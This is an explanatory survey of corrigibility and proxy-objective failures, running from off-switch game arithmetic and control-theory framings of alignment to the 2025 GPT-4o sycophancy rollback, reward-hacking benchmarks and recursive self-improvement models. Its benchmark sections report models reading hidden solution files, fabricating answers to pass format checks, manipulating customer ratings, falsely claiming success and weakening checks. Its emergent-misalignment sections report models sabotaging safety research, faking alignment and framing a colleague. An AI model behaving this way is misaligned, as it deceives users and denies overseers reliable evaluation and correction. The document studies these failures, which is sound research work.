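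Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) deny that rationality gives an agent even a bias towards keeping its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has, so rationality does not forbid the change. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that scores every plan by its present goal will give a low score to plans that replace that goal.

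### Indifference to shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility for a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. They also wanted a corrigible machine to avoid manipulating its programmers and to pass this disposition on to any machines it builds.

A fixed reward for shutdown does not produce this disposition. Suppose carrying on with its work is worth 10 to the machine. It then has a reason to prevent a shutdown that earns 5 and to provoke one that earns 15. Soares and colleagues therefore analysed a reward that always makes shutdown worth exactly as much as carrying on. The machine is then indifferent to the shutdown switch, so it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If disconnecting the switch saves electricity worth 0.01, the machine earns 10.01 by disconnecting it and 10 by leaving it alone.

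### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a machine with a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

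Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. If the person always decides correctly, the expected values are

acting at once = 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

switching off = 0

waiting = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Waiting is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because free information never makes a rational decision worse on average. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action and have no reason to wait.

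People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 2 × *e* = 1.2 − 2*e*

This falls to 0.4 when *e* is 40%, and above that rate the robot does better by acting at once. At an error rate of 10%, a press of the switch lowers the probability that the action is good from 60% to 14%. At 40%, a press lowers it only to 50%, so the robot no longer has a reason to obey.

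Whether the robot should wait depends on its own confidence as well as the person's reliability. If the robot assigns probability *p* to the action being good, where *p* is at least one half, waiting is better than acting only if the person's error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*, the probability that the robot would be wrong to act.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which waiting is worthwhile |
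|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

A robot can be right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several models of imperfectly rational people and finds that the robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch enabled. The table shows that uncertainty alone is not enough, since a robot that is 90% sure will still bypass a person who errs 15% of the time.

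### Machines that are unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, based a general proposal on this uncertainty. A machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, which it would have to learn from what people do. This directly addresses the chess robot example, because a machine that may be wrong about its objective can gain from correction. A machine that treated a reward model's score as certain would be in the last row of the table.

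Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, objected that the machine's uncertainty will shrink as it learns. It then gains less and less from waiting, as the lower rows of the table show. This does no harm if the machine has learned correctly, but its confidence may be mistaken. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that an action is good when the true probability is 60%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot acts at once, which has a true expected value of 0.4, when waiting would have been worth 1.1. Ryan Carey (2018) showed more generally that mistakes in programming a machine's beliefs about rewards can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

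Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, more so when it has more actions to choose from. Waiting also takes time. In the third row of the table, even a perfect judge improves the result by only 0.02, so the robot would act alone if the delay reduced the result by 0.05.

The machine also has to work out how people err before it can learn from them. A press of the switch may mean that the action was bad or that the person made a mistake, and a machine that assumes people often err can dismiss almost any correction as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another limitation of their model, in which the robot can learn about the objective only from the person with the switch. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide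 for itself.

Russell's proposal therefore works only if the designer gives the machine roughly the right amount of doubt and a roughly correct account of human error. It is still an improvement on the chess robot, for which no amount of human reliability would have helped.

### Alignment as control engineering

Other researchers treat alignment, making AI systems do what people intend, as a problem in control engineering. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), a blog post by Beren Millidge, applies this approach to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Much writing about the dangers of RSI assumes that people must give the first system exactly the right values and hope those values survive every later change. Millidge compared this to sending a rocket to Mars by aiming it perfectly at launch. On a straight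 path of 500 million kilometres, an error of a thousandth of a degree would put the rocket about 8,700 kilometres off course, more than twice the radius of Mars. Real spacecraft reach Mars by measuring and correcting their course on the way.

Millidge acknowledged that the same approach to AI needs a sensor, a set point, a reliable way to push the system back, and corrections that arrive before the next change. Correcting in time might be the easiest, since people could pause the system after each round of self-improvement. The sensor is harder. Suppose a system can drift from what people want in two ways, and each round enlarges both deviations by half. People can measure only the first, and they remove 60% of it after each round. The first deviation then shrinks to 0.6 times its previous size each round, so less than 1% of it is left after ten rounds. By then, the second is 58 times as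 large as at the start.

In the discussion under *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, one reader objected that "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them". The reader argued that people have only a vague idea of the set point and no reliable way to detect how far a model is from it. With such a detector, the reader claimed, they would not need control theory, because they could adjust the model until the reading was right. This last claim goes too far, since adjusting until the reading is right is itself a feedback loop, and a loop with too much gain or delay can run away even with a perfect sensor. The rest of the objection is sound. Tests can measure particular kinds of behaviour, but nobody has a sensor known to track the true objective in situations outside the tests.

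Another reader answered the rocket analogy differently, saying that pessimists think the first system may already have the wrong goals and accept correction only because it is weak, not that small errors will grow. Unlike a rocket, which never tries to disable its thrusters, a system like Omohundro's chess robot would try to disable the means of correcting it. Millidge's plan avoids this by starting with a model that is already fairly well aligned and corrigible. That is a much looser requirement than perfect alignment, but the plan still depends on getting the starting model roughly right.

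Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, proposed a formal version of the approach. It divides AI into ten layers, from hardware to society, and asks researchers to state what they can measure and change at each one. In a simple example, training changes a model's weights *w*, and a safety score *y* depends on them:

*y* = *c* · *w* + noise

The controller keeps *y* close to a target. The example assumes that developers know *c*, which links the weights to the score, and a set of ideal weights to steer towards. Anyone who knew the ideal weights could install them directly. Perrier recommended methods that allow for uncertainty and give probabilistic rather than absolute guarantees. Those methods can handle a noisy score, but not one that measures the wrong thing.

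In their "agent cybernetics", Wang and colleagues adapt Ashby's two loops and derive six design principles from classical laws, including requisite variety. Their account works best for writing code, where automatic tests show quickly and objectively whether a change worked. For training on human preferences, they conclude that improvement is limited by how faithfully the reward model represents the true objective. Perrier's critics would point to the same obstacle, and better control laws do not remove it. The outer loop adds another difficulty, because when an agent keeps failing to meet its goal, the loop may reformulate the goal itself instead of referring the problem to a person. It could then end the failures by making the goal easier, like a thermostat that turned its own dial down to 16°C.

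### From Goodhart's law to loss of control

Maier, Maier and David (2025) linked proxy failure to resistance to correction in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argued that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, and that the objective never perfectly captures what the developers want. Strong optimisation can make these gaps seriously harmful. A capable, general-purpose agent will also tend to protect itself and its goals, so people may permanently lose control of it. In their view, developers need a limit on optimisation because nobody can know in advance how much is too much.

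The first step is true but weak. Maier and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall into three parts: the model cannot represent the ideal solution, its training data are incomplete, and training stops before finding the best result. Each part is above zero in practice but may be very small. An image classifier that mislabels one picture in a million, for example, still does not perfectly satisfy its objective. Stopping training early, one of the limits they suggest, would enlarge the third part.

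The second step, that objectives are always somewhat wrong, has much better support from the history of proxies. The next step concerns how much harm that error does, and draws on work by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Adrien Majka. They studied what happens to the true objective as selection keeps only the models with the highest proxy scores. Optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common in the true objective than in the proxy's error, but can become useless or harmful if they are more common in the error. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. That is a reason for concern, but the harmful case is not likely just because it can't be ruled out. The proofs also cover only certain probability distributions, and training does more than select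 from a fixed pool of models.

A system can optimise harmfully while people remain able to correct it. The boat in the lagoon scored highly by going in circles, but nothing it did stopped OpenAI from changing its reward. Maier and colleagues rely on instrumental convergence to get from harmful optimisation to loss of control, which is in tension with the first step of their argument. If trained models do not maximise their objectives, a theorem about policies that do maximise them cannot settle how they will behave. Maier and colleagues reply in effect that training favours whatever raises the score, and that staying in operation and resisting modification raise it. This is plausible for an agent that trains on long tasks in which people might interrupt it and it could prevent them. It is much less plausible where interruptions never affect the score, or where training rewards the agent for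 accepting them.

Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, but nobody can measure that margin without knowing where the breaking point is. Their reasoning better supports optimising in small, reversible steps and checking the true objective after each one. This would not require knowing the breaking point in advance, but it would require a system that still accepts correction when a check goes badly.

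## 2025–2026: Proxy objectives in deployed AI systems

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it flattered people. The company had made a reversible change and checked the result before release, broadly in line with Maier and colleagues' reasoning. However, one of its main checks relied partly on the same measurement that had skewed the training.

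### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining flattery.

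A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while the buttons give them 5 and 8. If the buttons have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, then

lead of the frank answer = 2(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 2 − 5*w*

The frank answer scores half a point higher than the flattering one when the weight *w* is 30%, and half a point lower when it is 50%. Training therefore favours flattery once *w* exceeds 40%, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

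In this feedback loop, the buttons were one of the sensors, the weighted score was the proxy objective, and the correction was a training step that made high-scoring answers more likely. A button pressed right after an answer cannot record whether the advice turned out well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's staff formed a second feedback loop around the training, with tests as their sensors and the power to stop a release as their correction. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. A small group of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this check relied on much the same flawed signal as the training. Some expert testers gave a better signal by reporting that the model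 felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was encouraging anger and impulsive actions as well as flattering people. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when the numerical results look good.

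### Goblins

OpenAI's next case was much less harmful but took months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and staff noticed that they appeared mostly for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot.

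That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with the personality as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers with the creature words than to answers to the same task without them. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

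The personality reward was the sensor in this loop, and its score was a proxy for playful writing. The correction made high-scoring answers more common, including those that mentioned goblins. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for further training. Some of these mentioned goblins, which made goblins more likely in later answers. This is positive feedback, and it can continue after the original reward is removed.

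In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and it also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool. Staff could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but in this case mentions of goblins were already in the data used to train the next model.

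Staff found this habit partly because goblins are conspicuous. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples also turned up too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A tendency to sound slightly too confident could spread the same way and would be much harder to find by searching for words.

### Measuring reward hacking

Developers often use automatic tests as the reward for programming and similar work. A model can pass these tests by solving the problem, but it can also pass by finding the answers or interfering with the tests. Scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Evaluators use similar tests to measure what models can do. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that such hacking makes those measurements unreliable, even if the model broke no explicit rule, and puts models that respect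 the purpose of a task at a disadvantage.

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published rates of reward hacking under different instructions. Rogero (2026) reproduces them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer probably intended. If METR made 20 attempts with each wording, as the round figures suggest, the highest and lowest rates differ by only five attempts. That difference is weak evidence that any wording increased reward hacking, but the rates are all high enough to be strong evidence that no wording came close to preventing it.

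Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. According to the instructions, a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a customer-service model can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link less often to angry customers. Every leading model in the study exploited such opportunities in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least.

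The researchers also compared four pairs of models to measure the effect of reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the steps a model writes out before it answers. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by giving the first this training. The second model hacked between 32% and 170% more often than the first, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain part of the rise, because some of the first models could not get far enough in the complicated tasks to hack them.

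*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as searching computer logs, that they could complete without cheating. Reward-hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but learned afterwards mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning was not the only difference in their later training.

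Thaman found that the hacking rate rose for all 13 models when the honest solution took more effort but the available shortcuts stayed the same. The two models with a rate of zero rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be chance for any single model. Hacking also rose sharply once a job of several linked steps included a fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check for itself.

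### Newer models and conflicting rankings

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer models in August 2026. They gave each of 89 computing tasks a folder containing the official solution and tests, and software recorded whether the model opened those files. The table shows how often each model opened them under different instructions.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be an information leak" | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read this folder" |
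|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The headings paraphrase the instructions.)

The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicated that nobody should explore it, but the note they print only describes the folder's contents. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, told the user so and offered to start again without it. The other columns are better evidence of deliberate cheating because the instructions at least warned the model against shortcuts. All the figures are also too low in one respect, because the software could not detect hacks that did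 not touch the folder.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reported what models do when there is no answer to find. Gui chose 20 hard repair tasks from three large software projects, blocked internet access and removed later versions of the code. Nearly every model still tried to find the official repair, mostly on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded search was probably ordinary engineering. Gui could not include the GPT models because they did not work with the testing software.

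Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, but Rogero reports contrary evidence about one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had another AI model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at a public set of tasks. The reviewer judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Gui's tasks were new and sealed off, so the model may behave differently when it can find the answers. The two studies also used different judges and different definitions of cheating.

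Which models hack most also depends on the benchmark, the standard set of tasks used to compare them. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on one, where the tests contradicted the instructions, and at most 2% on the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the experiment with the folder and least often on the contradictory tests. A low hacking rate in one setting is therefore poor evidence of how often a model will hack in another.

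There is less evidence from everyday use. Rogero cites an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, which examined real sessions between programmers and coding models. Transluce found high rates of false claims of success and of attempts to weaken checks on the work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

### Do more capable models hack more?

More capable models can carry out more elaborate hacks, but studies disagree about whether they hack more often. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and another study, ImpossibleBench, found the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. A third, SpecBench, found less hacking in more capable models. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

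Thaman's results make a simple link between capability and hacking unlikely. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with a hacking rate of 0%, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% with a hacking rate of 11.8%.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, separates a model's ability to hack from its tendency to do so. The researchers trained two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of some kinds of hack and tested them on other kinds. When asked for hacks, both models found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. Smaller Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning. Greater ability makes more hacks possible, but training strongly affects whether a model uses them.

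### Does hacking lead to wider misbehaviour?

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning reward hacking could make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They first told a model about some hacks, either in its instructions or through specially written documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's coding tasks, where the hacks worked. The model learned to use the hacks, and it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Further training on human ratings removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

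Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour. One possible reason is that a model has already learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad characters, so training it to cheat may also strengthen the other traits of those characters.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom copied the design with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models readily learned to hack, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four worst runs where the instructions described the hacks, misbehaviour averaged between 4% and 6.4%. It reached 12.8% in a model that had learned about the hacks from documents. Much of that came from one test in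 which the model could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. It did so in 65% of attempts.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to reward hack led to essentially no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks and left the models to discover the hacks. The models also hacked some new tasks, though they often tried one idea and then stopped. Training did not increase misbehaviour on the tests from Anthropic's study. The researchers tried to cause the effect by telling a model during training that hacking was evil while still rewarding the hacks, but this made no difference.

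By contrast, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced Anthropic's result in *Shallow Beliefs*, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the possible hacks in the instructions. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. The effect is therefore not limited to Anthropic's systems, though learning to hack does not always produce it.

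Telling models about the hacks beforehand may explain part of the disagreement. All the experiments that produced wider misbehaviour included this step, but Yudelson and Ivanov's did not. They suggest that reading about hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait and perhaps to link that trait with malice. Their own models may instead have learned a collection of separate tricks. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or badly tuned.

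The choice of model probably matters too. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b both misbehave widely after training on examples of insecure code, but in the British experiments GPT-OSS 120b changed very little even when its instructions described the hacks. An experiment that trained Llama without a description of the hacks would help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the description.

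### Hacking a reward and seeking it

A model can hack because it has learned that a certain trick works, such as skipping difficult tests, without having learned to seek reward in general. Conversely, a model that does whatever it expects to earn reward may still behave well, because its graders reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this general reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research.

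They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader rewards a certain style of programming, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = rate of the style in the first copy − rate of the style in the second copy

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. Training on articles about a style may by itself make a model use it more, and subtracting the second copy's rate from the first's removes much of that effect.

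Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. The gap tended to grow during training. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed small. The later versions' honesty also depended much more on what they had learned about the grader. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether a late version kept its promise depended strongly on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the job.

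To check the method, the researchers measured a GPT-OSS 120b model that others had trained to hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results do not show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward. The method also does not show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

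Reward-seeking could explain how a model can often hack its reward and still pass tests of character. Yudelson and Ivanov saw almost no bad behaviour in tests where the model could not easily guess what would earn reward. Passing such tests is reassuring only if the model would also behave well when it expects a reward for behaving badly. The same doubt applies to corrigibility, since a model might accept correction only because it expects a grader to reward that.

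### Better tests and clearer instructions

The most direct remedy is to make the tests harder to exploit. Thaman protected the grading files, limited which other files the models could read, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. Together these measures cut hacking from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%. The best single measure reduced it by only 41.5%, so the measures evidently blocked different hacks. The models still completed 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before.

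Such tests help even more during training, because a hack that never works earns no reward. When Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of their tasks without the loopholes, the models did not develop the wider misbehaviour. But designers have to find the loopholes first, and Thaman expects this to become harder as models find subtler ones. Sealing the environment after training leaves the habit in place, as Gui's experiment showed. Containment can also fail, since agents have broken into outside systems during tests.

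Instructions can reduce hacking without any change to the tests. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, a general warning roughly halved the hacking rate in four of the five models but raised it in the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A precise prohibition nearly eliminated hacking in the same four models. But a designer who knows enough to write the precise prohibition could usually close the loophole instead, so the general warning is the more realistic case.

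Letting the model skip an impossible task can also reduce hacking. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' test with the empty file, this permission lowered the hacking rate to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. Similar permission worked less well in the programming tests.

Developers might also penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, but this can teach the model to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

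### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a remedy, called inoculation prompting, that is meant to keep hacking from leading to other misbehavior without stopping the hacking itself. During training, they tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but it is no longer disobeying anyone, so the training may not strengthen a general tendency to misbehave. Researchers still poorly understand why this works.

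Later tests had mixed results. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models given this permission hacked but misbehaved no more than models that had never learned to hack. The British researchers found no measurable benefit, although their models had less misbehaviour to prevent.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance, to protect a model during later training outside its developers' control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and defended this view in debate. Yet after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without the documents. The model's statements about hacking were a poor guide to how further training would change it.

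Inoculation can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour, with instructions that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved again when given instructions that resembled the ones from training, even when those instructions had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, which is closer to how developers use inoculation in reinforcement learning.

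Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. None of the model's answers showed misbehaviour when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% did when it was a fishing trip. A developer who tested only the road-trip prompt would have missed the misbehaviour.

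## 2023–2026: Is AI research becoming a runaway loop?

AI companies now use their models to write training code, run experiments and look for faults in the next generation of models. This recursive self-improvement is a form of positive feedback. Whether it leads to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted in 1965 depends on the loop's gain, which researchers have recently tried to estimate.

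### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of this loop that included chips and spending as well as software. Eth and Davidson (2025) focused on software alone in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They asked whether progress would keep speeding up if AI systems could do all of a company's AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

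The answer depends on a number *r*, which here is not the ratio between Good's successive improvements. Each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, capability doubles *r* times:

capability = (total research)^*r*

"Capability" here means how much research the AI can do in a day. Software that needs half as much computing power, for example, lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

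To double capability, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the AI doing that research is now twice as fast. Therefore

time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
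|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% as long | 2.4 months | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1 | Just as long | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 135% as long | 20 months | 7 years | 27 years |

In effect, *r* is the loop gain counted in doublings, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Below 1, capability keeps growing, but more and more slowly, unlike armaments in Richardson's equations, which settled at a fixed level.

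At *r* = 1.5, the model produces infinitely many doublings within 29 months, so the model must fail before then. One reader of Eth and Davidson's paper compared AI software to circuits that multiply numbers. Engineers improved these circuits for years, but each chip technology has a best possible design. The reader asked whether the best AI software would be ten times or 10,000 times as good as the first system able to do all the research. At *r* = 1.5, the loop would reach a tenfold gain after about 16 months and a 10,000-fold gain only a year later.

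### Estimating *r*

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of a company's research, so Eth and Davidson estimated *r* from research by people. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For example, if software doubled in efficiency every eight months while research effort doubled every twelve, *r* would be 12/8, or 1.5. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1.

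The uncertainty is large. A later model by Davidson and Houlden lets *r* vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 60% as long.

The number of researchers is also only a proxy for research effort, because companies were buying more chips for experiments at the same time. If chips and researchers matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of their product. If the number of researchers doubled once a year and the number of chips doubled twice a year, research effort doubled 1.5 times a year, and the same record of software progress now gives an *r* of 1. At that value, each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the last. But if the number of chips is fixed, as the scenario requires, an AI twice as capable speeds up research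 by only √2, so each doubling takes 2/√2, or 1.41, times as long as the last. Progress would therefore slow down, although the same record had seemed to imply that it would accelerate. The Bank of England had a similar problem when it applied an equation from one set of conditions to another.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of capability lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the speed of research doubles again, and in this example successive doublings take equal time. The argument therefore depends largely on whether small experiments remain informative as models grow. They also argue that more efficient software could shorten the months it takes to train each new generation of models.

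Some work may be impossible to automate. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole job gets only about nine times faster, and speeding up that 90% further can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. In its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

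Another reader of Eth and Davidson's paper expected software that nobody evaluates to overfit its own measures, an example of Goodhart's law. A research system that judges its own successors by benchmark scores could raise those scores faster and faster while progress toward the true objective lags behind.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI estimated that its agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, completed 46% of researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks had changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

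The results also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding tool had helped generate important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

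These success rates show that agents can do more of the work, but not that better models arrive sooner. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) interpreted OpenAI's charts as evidence of a bottleneck. Agent use had grown by about 900% since July, and each contributor was changing roughly eight times as much code, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips would produce that pattern, but so would larger experiments.

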